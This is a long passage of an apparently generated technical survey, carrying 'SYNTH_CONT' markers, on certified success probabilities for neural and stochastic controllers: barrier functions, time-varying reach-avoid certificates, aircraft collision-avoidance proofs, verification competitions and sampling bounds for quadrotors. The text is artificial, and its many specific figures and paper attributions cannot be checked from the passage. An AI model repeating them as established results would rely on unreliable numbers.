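In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) reversed the roles by using a degree-4 polynomial as the barrier and a neural network as the system. For each task, they trained one network to imitate the plant and its controller together, mapping the current state to the next, and then added Gaussian noise. The guarantee covers this network with its noise, but not the simulator that the network learned from.

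Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into cells, enclose the network between two linear functions on each cell, and search for the barrier with the smallest η + βN, where N is the number of time steps. The certified probability is then 1 − (η + βN). They do not state N for their results, but the printed values fit this formula only if N = 1. For the cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, β is 0.385 and the certified probability is 0.599. With N = 2, βN would be 0.77, and the certified probability could be at most 0.23.

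The table below uses the finest division into cells for each network. The last column shows the number of steps after which the same barrier gives no guarantee. A barrier optimised for a longer horizon might do somewhat better. The Husky is a wheeled robot that has to stay in a lane, and the acrobot is a two-link pendulum.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | Certified safe for one step | Proof time (minutes) | Last step with a bound above zero |
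|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 99.5% | 0.4 | about 200 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 49.2% | 6.3 | 2 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 59.9% | 225 | 2 |
| Husky | 4 | 1 × 256 | 4,800 | 53.9% | 346 | 2 |
| Husky | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 38.4% | 401 | 1 |
| Husky | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0% | 171 | none |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 8.8% | 26 | 1 |

The best four-variable guarantee, for the Husky, lasts 0.2 seconds, or two time steps. Guarantees weaken with network depth as well as system dimension. The five-layer pendulum network gets half the certified value of the one-layer network, even with four times as many cells. The larger systems also have few cells per axis, about eight when 4,800 cells cover four dimensions.

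Mazouz and colleagues then added a second, non-neural controller, which applies a constant push in each cell where the barrier grows too fast. This raised the certified value to at least 95%, their threshold, for every network in the table that had fallen short. It also cut β to 10^−6. If that value is accurate, the four-variable, one-layer Husky would stay safe for an hour, or 36,000 steps, with probability at least 91.7%. But β is exactly 10^−6 for all the networks treated with the tighter linear bounds, across all systems. That looks more like the optimiser's lower limit than a measured growth rate, and multiplying it by 36,000 would also multiply any error in it.

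### Certificates that change with time

A barrier that uses one function for every step has to work equally well with one step left and with a hundred. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* drops this restriction. Its time-varying certificate is a sequence of functions R(x, 0), R(x, 1), up to R(x, H), where R(x, i) stands for the chance of success from x with i steps left. Three requirements do most of the work:

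- With no steps left, R is at most a small slack α₀ at every state outside the target.
- With i steps left, R is at most 1 + αᵢ on the target and at most αᵢ on the unsafe set.
- In between, R(x, i) is at most the expected value of R one step later with i − 1 steps left, plus αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ.

If γ is the lowest value of R(x, H) on the initial set, the reach-avoid probability within H steps is at least γ − α_H − (β₁ + … + β_H). The walk needs no slack, and the best such sequence for it is the backward recursion from the first section, which gives 75% for one step and 98.0% for ten. For a continuous plant model, each R(x, i) has to be a polynomial, and the slack terms account for the resulting error.

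The time-invariant version uses a single function R and gives the bound γ − α − Hβ. As printed, its conditions do not guarantee this bound for a finite horizon. On the walk, the exact success probability over unlimited time satisfies all of them with α = β = 0, so the formula would guarantee at least a 99.17% chance of success within one step, but the true probability is 75%. The proof starts with zero steps remaining, where R must be at most α outside the target, but the conditions do not require this. The bound holds over unlimited time if the system is certain to leave the region between the target and the unsafe set, which Gaussian noise in every direction ensures when that region is bounded. It is therefore fair to compare the time-varying values only with the time-invariant values for unlimited time.

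| Plant model | Time-invariant, unlimited time | Time-varying, fixed horizon | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch and speed, 3 variables | 90% (degree 24, 417 s) | 99% over 30 steps (degree 6, 1,124 s) | 99% |
| Temperature of two rooms | 58% (degree 12, 589 s) | 81% over 10 steps (degree 8, 453 s) | 85% |
| Temperature of three rooms | 0% (degree 8, 5,289 s) | 74% over 10 steps (degree 6, 5,989 s) | 82% |

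The time-varying certificates give probabilities closer to the simulated rates, even though they guarantee success by a deadline. They can do this because they use polynomials of lower degree. A polynomial of degree 24 in three variables has 2,925 coefficients, while one of degree 6 has 84, so even 31 polynomials of degree 6 have fewer coefficients in total. At equal degree, the worst-case computation for the time-varying version is greater by a factor of (H + 1)³ for H steps, or nearly 30,000 for 30 steps. On a 50-step example from earlier work, the time-varying certificate proved a probability of 78% at degree 6, while the earlier conditions reached only 61% at degree 18.

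The same work has a time-varying version for unlimited time, which adds one more function after step k and allows it no slack. For the aircraft with k = 10, it certifies a 98% chance of success. The induction in the proof already gives this value for k + 1 steps, so this is in effect an 11-step guarantee. It also holds for any longer horizon, because the chance of success can't fall as the deadline gets later. The direct calculation certified 82% for 20 steps, which is therefore at least 16 points too low.

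All of these tests use polynomial or linear plant models, and none has a neural controller. The aircraft has a standard linear feedback law, and any controller the method designs along with the certificate is also linear. Applying the method to a neural controller would first require enclosing the controller between simpler functions, as Mazouz and colleagues do, which would lose some of the precision gained from the time-varying form.

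### Guarantees in continuous time

All the guarantees so far apply only at discrete time steps, and dividing time into steps also changes the dynamics. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) give an example of a continuous system that decays towards zero at a rate of 0.5, but whose discrete-time version decays at a rate of 0.69. They describe their work as the first to train neural certificates with formal guarantees for stochastic systems in continuous time.

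The plant model is now a stochastic differential equation, dX = f dt + g dW, where f is the drift and g scales the random motion W. The expected change per step becomes an expected rate of change. For one variable, this rate is

GV = f·V′ + ½·g²·V″.

The second term comes from the noise, which raises V on average wherever V curves upwards. The formula needs second derivatives, so the certificate can't use the common ReLU activation, which has a kink. Neustroev and colleagues use smooth activations instead.

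Their reach-avoid-stay certificate limits the probability of two increases in V. The first is between the initial set and the unsafe set, where a tenfold increase limits the failure probability to 10%, as for a RASM. The second is inside the target. V must be low in some inner region, at least ten times higher at the target's edge, and decreasing in expectation everywhere between the two. A trajectory that has reached the inner region then has at most a 10% chance of reaching the edge. Where both parts hold, the system reaches the target and stays there with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

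The network trains on sampled states, and after every 1,000 training steps a verifier bounds V and GV on each cell of a grid. To leave room for loose bounds, the training aims for ratios of 40 in order to prove ratios of 10. Neustroev and colleagues tested two systems with two state variables, using 0.9 as the required probability for both parts:

- An inverted pendulum with a neural controller. It starts hanging down, within 45 degrees of the lowest point, and has to swing to within 90 degrees of upright. The verifier ran 3.2 times on average and took 14.9 seconds each time.
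- A two-variable geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows in proportion to its state, with a linear controller. The verifier ran 11.2 times on average and took 21.1 seconds each time.

On a laptop, verification takes about 50 seconds for the pendulum and four minutes for the Brownian motion, not counting training.

The pendulum can't have a 90% chance of staying in the target forever, because its noise has the same strength everywhere and will eventually push it out of any bounded target with probability 1. The guarantee of staying fails because V has to fall in expectation only outside the inner region. Inside it, noise can carry the trajectory back out, and each exit gives it another chance to climb to the edge. The 10% limit covers one such climb, but over unlimited time there may be infinitely many. Neustroev and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium,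 which would let the system settle, but the pendulum doesn't meet that assumption. Its 90% chance of reaching the target safely doesn't depend on the guarantee of staying.

For the Brownian motion, the noise does vanish at zero, and the state can easily stay in the target. The printed equation has the controller pushing the state outwards, presumably because of a sign error. With the sign corrected, the 76th power of the distance from the origin never rises in expectation. Once the state is within 20 of the origin, the probability that it ever gets 25 away, the distance to the nearest edge of the target, is at most (20/25)^76, or about 4 × 10^−8. The certified 90% is therefore a correct but very loose lower bound. Only the Brownian motion can stay in its target forever, and its controller is not neural; the pendulum is the only system here with a neural controller.

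Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, keep the reach-avoid part of this certificate and change the training. They compute the worst possible violation of each condition on every cell and add these up into the training loss, instead of training on sampled points and verifying afterwards. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, which completes the proof. The method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells to limit the number of cells. Because the loss also depends on the controller, the same training can adjust the controller until a certificate exists for it. They report hard guarantees for systems with up to five state variables.

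For systems with ten or more variables, they fix all layers of the network except the last and fit that layer to a large sample of states with a linear program. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. If that part lies across the only route to the target, every trajectory that reaches the target passes through it, and the certified probability may not hold. Conditions that hold in 99.9% of the state space therefore do not guarantee any particular reach-avoid probability.

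### Steps and seconds

The same number of steps can cover very different lengths of time. Ten steps last 50 minutes in the room-temperature model, where each step takes five minutes, but one second for the Husky. At 0.05 seconds per step, an hour is 72,000 steps, while the longest fixed horizon in any of these tests is 50 steps. In the table, "safe" means only that the system avoids the unsafe set. The first row repeats the discrete-time results of Žikelić and colleagues.

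| Method | System | Neural controller? | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time | Certified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASM | three two-variable tasks | yes | unlimited, until arrival | unlimited, until arrival | reach-avoid 90.4% to 93.3% |
| Neural barrier | linear population model | no | 10 | not stated | safe 99.997% |
| Neural barrier | polynomial system | no | 10 | 1 time unit | safe 99.2% |
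| Neural barrier | Dubins car | no | 10 | 1 time unit | safe 87.0% |
| Polynomial barrier, neural model | pendulum, one hidden layer | inside the model | 1 | not stated | safe 99.5% |
| Polynomial barrier, neural model | Husky, four variables, one hidden layer | inside the model | 1 | 0.1 seconds | safe 53.9% |
| Time-varying certificate | aircraft | no | 30 | 3 seconds | reach-avoid 99% |
| Time-varying certificate | two rooms | no | 10 | 50 minutes | reach-avoid 81% |
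| Time-varying certificate | three rooms | no | 10 | 50 minutes | reach-avoid 74% |
| Continuous-time certificate | pendulum | yes | none (continuous) | unlimited, until arrival | reach-avoid 90% |
| Continuous-time certificate | geometric Brownian motion | no | none (continuous) | unlimited, including the stay | reach-avoid 90%, stay 90% |

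## What has been certified for quadrotors, road vehicles and aircraft?

The most detailed proof of a failure probability for a neural controller of a vehicle or aircraft concerns collision avoidance between two aircraft. ACAS X is a family of warning systems that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. It looks up its advice in a numeric table so large that it strains the memory of aircraft computers. Neural networks can approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space, but their advice may differ from the table's at untested points. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) proved an upper limit on how often such networks would let two aircraft come too close.

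### The chance of a near mid-air collision

The networks belong to VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the vertical logic of ACAS X. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The state has five variables: the altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to the one carrying the system (the ownship), the vertical rates of both, the time τ until they are within 500 ft horizontally, and the advisory from the previous second. The nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft per minute". Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

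Each encounter starts with τ at 40 seconds, and the system gives one advisory per second, so the horizon is 40 steps. An encounter fails if the altitudes differ by less than 100 ft when τ reaches zero. Since τ always reaches zero, every encounter ends in either a failure or a safe passing. One minus the failure probability is therefore a reach-avoid probability, with safe passing as the target.

The randomness in the plant model comes from the accelerations. Each second, the intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, accelerates downwards at g/8, or keeps its vertical rate, with equal probability. The ownship follows the advisory from the previous second, to represent a short delay, but 20% of the time it accelerates in the wrong direction. For example, after an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft per minute, it accelerates downwards at g/3 with probability 50%, downwards at g/2 with probability 30%,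 and upwards at g/3 with probability 20%.

Katz and colleagues divide the state space into cells and run Reluval, a tool that bounds a network's outputs over a region, on each cell to list every advisory the network might issue there. If the list has several advisories, they assume that the network could issue any of them at every point in the cell. For example, if climbing from a cell has a failure probability of at most 2% and descending has one of at most 10%, the cell's bound is 10%, even if the network advises descent in only one corner.

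The rest is the worst-case backward recursion from the first section, starting from τ = 0. It weights the worst landing cells by the acceleration probabilities and keeps the result for the worst advisory, which gives a proved upper bound on the failure probability.

Over 40 steps, these worst-case errors can add up until the bound is uninformative. Katz and colleagues measured this on a reduced model that fixes the intruder's descent rate at 90 ft per second, which removes one state variable. They first split cells only where a network might give more than one advisory, and got an upper bound of 100% on the failure probability. They then also split cells during the recursion, wherever the failure probabilities of the possible next cells differed by more than a threshold.

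| Splitting during the recursion | Threshold | Cells | Time | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| where next cells differ | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| where next cells differ | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| where next cells differ | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
| where next cells or advisories differ | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

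Every row uses the same networks and plant model. A uniform grid with the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

On the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The failure bound over all starting states with τ at 40 seconds is 6.05%, which gives a certified lower bound of 93.95% on the probability of success. In the worst cell, the ownship descends at nearly 100 ft per second, the limit of the model, towards an intruder about 660 ft below it that descends at 78 ft per second. The failure bound is 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight, 4.62% if the ownship starts out climbing at 60 ft per second, and 4.37% if both aircraft start out climbing at that rate.

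Katz and colleagues compared these bounds with two estimates. They ran the recursion on the original table, interpolating between its entries, and simulated the networks 1,000 times from each of many starting points. The table gave slightly lower probabilities than the networks. The simulations showed high risk in the same cells, though the high-risk region was a little smaller. The bound was never below either estimate. With 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 4% can be measured only to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the simulations can't show how much of the last percentage point is looseness in the proof.

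A 6% chance of a near mid-air collision would be very high for a real warning system, and much of it probably comes from the plant model. While the advisory is "clear of conflict", the modelled ownship randomly accelerates up or down at g/3 in two seconds out of three. Over 40 seconds, its vertical rate would drift by about 55 ft per second (one standard deviation), or 3,300 ft per minute, without any instruction to climb or descend. Katz and colleagues call their response model conservative, and the table gives nearly the same result under the same random accelerations. Their bound is also for the worst starting state, not an average over the encounters that aircraft actually have.

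### The same task without probabilities

Two years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, asked whether a near mid-air collision was possible at all. They bounded the advisories on each cell in the same way, but then moved forward in time and collected every cell the aircraft could reach under any acceleration within fixed limits. Their vertical model assumes that the intruder flies level, which removes one state variable. Bounding the networks on all 653,600 cells took 5.5 processor-hours.

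The acceleration limits depend on a tolerance δ. After an ordinary advisory to climb or descend, the ownship must accelerate in the right direction at between 12.2 − δ and 12.2 + δ ft/s². Under "clear of conflict", it may accelerate at up to 3 + δ ft/s² in either direction. With δ = 0, the aircraft are proved to be at least 390 ft apart vertically when τ reaches zero. With δ = 5 the proved separation falls to 101 ft, and with δ = 6 the proof fails. The method overestimates what is reachable, so the networks may still be safe when the proof fails. Where the proof succeeds, the guarantee has no time limit. At δ = 0, the set of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds after τ reaches zero, which proves that the aircraft remain safe even if one stays directly above the other indefinitely.

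This proof gives a failure probability of zero if the accelerations always stay within its limits, but in the later probabilistic model of Katz and colleagues they almost never do so for a whole encounter. Even with δ = 5, an acceleration in the wrong direction breaks the limits. Under an advisory, that happens in one second out of five, so the chance of staying within the limits for five seconds in a row is 33%. Under "clear of conflict", only 34% of the modelled accelerations are within the limits.

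Julian and Kochenderfer also found that small uncertainties could break the proof. If the pilot may respond up to three seconds late, a near mid-air collision becomes reachable, because the network can keep reversing its advice. Preventing a second reversal restored the proof. They then tested HorizontalCAS, a similar system that tells the aircraft to turn, using 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft if the aircraft turn at exactly the assumed rates, but fails if they deviate slightly. Networks retrained to give more warnings tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed when the intruder was as fast as the ownship, and when measured positions could be wrong by 5%.

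### Road vehicles

For cars, the clearest published probability is for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) proves that a neural cruise controller has at most an 8.4% chance of failing within seven steps. The computation took 85 minutes.

All the randomness in this result comes from the controller, which draws each action at random using probabilities computed by the network. The plant model is deterministic. The 8.4% is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the network's random choices cause a failure. It does not cover a lead driver who brakes erratically, a noisy distance sensor or a wet road. Bacci and Parker note that their method could include other random events with a finite number of outcomes, such as faults in carrying out an action.

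The method groups similar states together and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of each action within each group. If the network's probability of accelerating ranges from 2% to 6% across a group, and accelerating is the dangerous choice, the recursion uses 6%. Wide intervals make the result useless, so the method splits groups where the network's probabilities vary a lot.

This method builds only the groups that the system can reach from its starting states, rather than a grid over the whole state space. However, the number of groups can grow with every step, which keeps the horizon short. In the earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker verified a pendulum and a cartpole whose controllers have a 20% chance of carrying out each action twice. Those calculations also stopped at seven steps. The pendulum required up to 225,000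 groups and about 50 minutes, and the cartpole required 75,000 groups and about 30 minutes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gets its guarantee by restricting the agent's actions rather than by analysing the network. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of meeting a requirement, first works out which actions in each state keep the car safe with probability 99.99%. The learning agent may then choose only among those actions, so the guarantee holds whatever it has learned. Even an agent that chose among them at random drove safely. The restricted policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, which is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it. At 95% confidence, that result supports only an upper limit of 0.03% on the collision probability, while the guarantee allows 0.01%.

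Two searches of arXiv found no proved probability for lane keeping with a neural controller. The closest results are those already given for two car-like robots, the Dubins car (87.0% over ten steps, without a neural controller) and the four-variable Husky (53.9% for one step).

Some proofs for road vehicles hold for unlimited time but give no probability. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reuses safety proofs from control theory to prove that a particular network is safe forever. Its case studies are adaptive cruise control, collision avoidance based on ACAS X, and steering under uncertainty. The method has to rule out every failure the model allows, however unlikely, so it cannot prove safety for a plant model in which a rare gust or skid could cause a crash.

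### Vehicles in the annual verification competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, with a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve benchmark systems and five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same systems with four of those tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, and describes their verdicts as essentially unchanged.

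Six of the twelve systems are vehicles, mobile robots or aircraft. Most tools compute a region that encloses every state the system can reach in the given time. A tool returns "verified" if the whole region meets the requirement, "falsified" if it confirms a run that violates the requirement, and "unknown" otherwise.

| Model | State variables | Horizon | Requirement | 2026 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
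| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | keep a safe distance when the lead car brakes | verified by all four tools |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 10 s | reach a small target region | verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Navigation robot | 4 | 6 s | avoid one obstacle and reach a goal | ordinary network: verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach; robustly trained network: verified by all four |
| VerticalCAS | 4 | 10 s | stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder | depends on the starting descent rate |
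| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | stay within limits on sideways position and three angles | falsified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | reach a narrow altitude band and stay there | verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach; unknown for JuliaReach |

None of these verdicts is a probability. The plant models have no random disturbance, though the unicycle has a tiny bounded error and VerticalCAS allows a choice of pilot accelerations. In a deterministic plant, each starting state either succeeds or fails, so "verified" means that every starting state succeeds and "falsified" means that at least one fails. JuliaReach falsified the airplane by starting it at the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane broke the sideways limit within 0.7 seconds. The verdict would be the same whether 1% or 99% of the starting states failed. Verifying a controller without wind also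 puts no bound on its success probability with wind.

The verdicts also depend heavily on the chosen starting states. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car that commanded zero acceleration for all five seconds would pass too. By the benchmark's equations, it would end about 67 metres behind the braking car, and the required distance is about 52 metres. So the benchmark tests whether the tools can handle the network, but it is weak evidence of how well the network drives.

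No network could pass VerticalCAS at the two fastest of its four descent rates. The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft per second, and the strongest climb acceleration in the model is g/3. At 28.5 ft per second, a pilot who climbed that hard from the first second would still come within 100 ft of the intruder's altitude after two seconds, from every start. At 25.5 ft per second, the same is true for starts less than 129.5 ft above the intruder. The tools falsified the cases at both rates. A falsified case doesn't mean a near mid-air collision, because the ten-second test ends 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The only real difference between the pilots is at 22.5 ft per second, where the network passes with a pilot who accelerates at the middle permitted rate but fails with the worst permitted one.

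The quadrotor is the most relevant entry for drones. Its state has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the controls every 0.1 seconds. The drone starts level, within 0.4 units of the origin along each axis and with velocities of up to 0.4. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could verify it only from a starting set a hundredth as wide in each position and velocity variable. The task has no wind or obstacles, so even a full verification shows only that this drone can climb to a set height in still air.

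### Quadrotors with some form of proof

Three arXiv searches, without a wider web search, found no proved reach-avoid probability for a full quadrotor model with a neural controller. A uniform grid over the full model's 12 state variables, or 13 if four numbers describe the orientation, is computationally infeasible. The point-mass Drone4D has a neural controller and a certified probability, but only four state variables.

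*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) designs a controller that flies a quadrotor to the origin while avoiding obstacles with a proven probability of at least 99.9%. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. During flight, the controller solves an optimisation problem that includes the safety requirement, rather than using a neural network. The paper's 1,000 simulated trajectories could not have confirmed the 99.9% on their own, since even 1,000 runs without a collision would show only that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

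Other work proves stability instead of a reach-avoid probability. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) trains a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory, and a safe set of starting states. A quadcopter that starts in this set stays in it and converges to its equilibrium, even if physical parameters vary within the assumed range. The guarantee no longer holds if a gust pushes the quadcopter out of the set, and the proof doesn't give the probability of such a gust.

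In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a neural policy selects one of 81 settings for a conventional flight controller. A common certificate covers all 81 over a prescribed set of starting states, so the guarantee holds whichever one the network picks. The policy is limited to these settings. The certificate applies to the nominal model, while the tests with a 1.5 m/s wind and a 60-millisecond sensing delay are simulations.

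A safety shield, which overrides a learned controller when the system is about to leave a verified region, works in a similar way and can produce a probability. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested one on a pendulum and on a drone in wind. With little noise, the lower bound on the probability of safety was 1 for both systems, and neither had any safety violations with the shield. With more noise, the bound fell below 1 for both, to 0.97 for the pendulum, and violations with the shield rose to 13 for the pendulum and 1,076 for the drone. Without the shield, the pendulum had 1,890 violations at this noise level. As with the permitted actions in the driving study, the bound applies to the shielded system, not to the network alone.

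### Guarantees from sampled flights

Proofs do not yet cover full quadrotors, so researchers often use statistics instead. By the calculation for failure-free runs in the first section (the zero-failure rule), 13,809 independent runs without a failure show with confidence 1 − 10^−6 that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a controller that fails in 0.1% of runs would complete them all with probability just under one in a million.

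The calculation doesn't involve the number of state variables or the size of the network, so it is as easy for 12 variables as for two, provided someone can simulate the system. At 95% confidence the same 0.1% limit needs 2,995 runs if none fails, and cutting the chance of a wrong claim from one in twenty to one in a million takes less than five times as many. Failures don't invalidate the method, but they raise the number of runs needed. At a confidence of 1 − 10^−6, the 0.1% limit takes about 16,700 runs if one fails and about 25,400 if five do.

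*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies this reasoning to networks that predict which states are safe. The scenario method draws random states from the predicted safe set, counts how many are unsafe, and converts the count into an upper bound on the unsafe fraction at a chosen confidence level.

Conformal prediction ranks N simulated runs by how close each one came to an obstacle. If a new run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it comes closer than all N earlier runs is at most 1/(N + 1), or 0.1% for N = 999. This is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that could have been drawn. For up to 37% of those sets, the chance that the next run comes closer than all the earlier ones is higher than 0.1%. Reducing that 37% to one in a million again takes 13,809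 runs.

Both methods bound the failure rate averaged over the distribution from which the starting states were drawn, whereas a RASM bounds it for every starting state. The difference is large in high dimensions. Suppose the starting states fill a box in 12 dimensions and the controller always crashes from a smaller box inside it. If the smaller box covers 56% of the range of every variable, it takes up only about 0.1% of the volume, so the controller could pass a test for a 0.1% failure rate. In two dimensions, a box with 0.1% of the volume covers only about 3% of each range.

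A guarantee depends on the distribution of starting states, so one for uniformly drawn states does not apply to a drone that always takes off from the same corner.

These methods can also be useful when some runs fail. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) validates a network that imitates a model predictive controller, avoiding the need to solve an optimisation problem at every step. It tests four versions of the network on the same 1,388 simulated scenarios and sets the limit at the fourth-worst run, discarding the three worst. For one version, it shows with confidence 1 − 10^−6 that the average thrust over a 60-second run falls below 111.346 kN with probability at most 2%. If no runs could be discarded, about 750 scenarios would be enough for the four controllers, but the single worst run would then set the limit.

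For quadrotors, published samples are much smaller. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a policy on a simplified quadrotor model, where it outputs only the desired pitch angle, then runs it on the full-order model with a conventional inner controller that tracks this angle. When the inner controller responds strongly enough, the failure probability, estimated by simulation at a chosen set of starting states, drops to zero at all of them. The theory that transfers safety from the simplified model to the full one also depends on how quickly the policy changes its commands, which the method does not strictly limit during flight.

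*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports enough simulated flights to calculate an upper limit on a quadrotor's collision rate. A neural network represents a control barrier function, which marks the boundary of the safe states, and an optimiser adjusts each command to keep the quadrotor inside that boundary. An extra check brakes the quadrotor if the adjusted command still looks dangerous. With this check, none of 576 flights around obstacles collided, which supports a collision rate of at most 0.52% at 95% confidence. Without it, five of the 576 collided, by at most 6.6 cm, which is a rate of 0.87% with a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%. These collisions happened even though the network's barrier condition held at 99.1% of the tested states near hover and at 99.9% or more elsewhere.

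The 0.52% limit assumes that the 576 flights are independent, but many of them share a map. On one map, twelve flights start from different points. If every map has twelve starts, there are only 48 maps. Flights on the same map are likely to succeed or fail together, since a narrow gap that traps one drone may trap others. If all twelve always had the same outcome, the sample would contain only 48 independent results, and the limit at 95% confidence would rise to about 6%.

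## How far do the bounds lie below simulated success rates?

A certified lower bound p can't exceed the true success probability, so it normally lies somewhat below the simulated success rate s. The apparent size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as the difference s − p, in percentage points, or as the ratio (1 − p)/(1 − s), which divides the certified bound on the failure rate by the simulated failure rate. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal, and a ratio of 50 means the proof allows a failure rate 50 times the simulated one.

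The difference in success rates and the ratio of failure rates can give different impressions of how loose a bound is. *Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* (2026) applies one method to the collision-avoidance benchmark at two noise levels. With the benchmark's own noise, the certified bound is 97.34% and the simulated rate is 99.97%. With four times as much noise, they are 92.68% and 95.12%. The differences are 2.6 and 2.4 points, so by this measure the two proofs are about equally loose. But the certified bound on failure is about 89 times the simulated failure rate at low noise (2.66/0.03) and 1.5 times at high noise (7.32/4.88). Simulated failures make up two thirds of the failure bound at high noise, while at low noise nearly all of it comes from looseness in the proof.

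The difference is the more useful measure when a failure only means trying again, but the ratio matters more when a failure destroys the vehicle, because it shows how much safer the controller may be than its certificate guarantees.

### Replacing the neural controller by a polynomial

The 2026 method trains a neural controller by reinforcement learning, then fits a polynomial to the network's actions at sampled states, minimising the largest error. It discards the network and searches for a polynomial RASM by sum-of-squares optimisation. The guarantee covers only the polynomial controller, so a poor fit to the network could make that controller perform worse but could not invalidate the proof.

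The search tries to maximise the probability. Žikelić and colleagues instead fix a required probability in advance and look for a certificate that proves it, so their bounds depend partly on when they stopped trying higher probabilities.

A RASM bound holds for every starting state, so the paper simulates each polynomial controller 20,000 times from each of 1,000 random starting states and reports the success rate from the worst state.

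| System | State variables | Certified | Simulated, worst start | Difference (points) | Ratio | Proof time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.26% | 99.99% | 0.7 | 74 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 98.69% | 99.02% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 97.34% | 99.97% | 2.6 | 89 | 2.5 |
| Chain system | 4 | 95.45% | 98.19% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Raychaudhuri system | 4 | 75.28% | 89.24% | 14.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
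| Stabilisation system | 5 | 86.44% | 90.57% | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 6 | 63.99% | 89.92% | 25.9 | 3.6 | 52.2 |

By difference, the aircraft has by far the loosest proof. By ratio, the loosest proofs are for two of the smallest systems.

The ratio for the linear system could be much higher than 74, because picking the worst of many noisy estimates exaggerates the failure rate, most of all when failures are rare. A rate of 99.99% means that the worst of the 1,000 starting states had about two failures in 20,000 runs. If every starting state had the same failure probability of 2.5 in a million, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one of them showed two or more failures. The failure bound of 0.74% would then be about 3,000 times the true value.

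For the same three two-variable tasks, Žikelić and colleagues certified bounds of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. The new bounds are higher, but the controllers also differ, so the published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from safer controllers and how much from tighter proofs.

The paper attributes the large gap for the aircraft to the difficulty of finding a flexible enough certificate in six dimensions. A polynomial in six variables has 924 coefficients at degree 6 and 3,003 at degree 8, compared with 45 for a degree 8 polynomial in two variables. The certified controllers for the four larger systems all have degree 1, so each action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. These results extend reach-avoid certificates to six state variables, but not for neural controllers.

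### A point mass with a learned plant model

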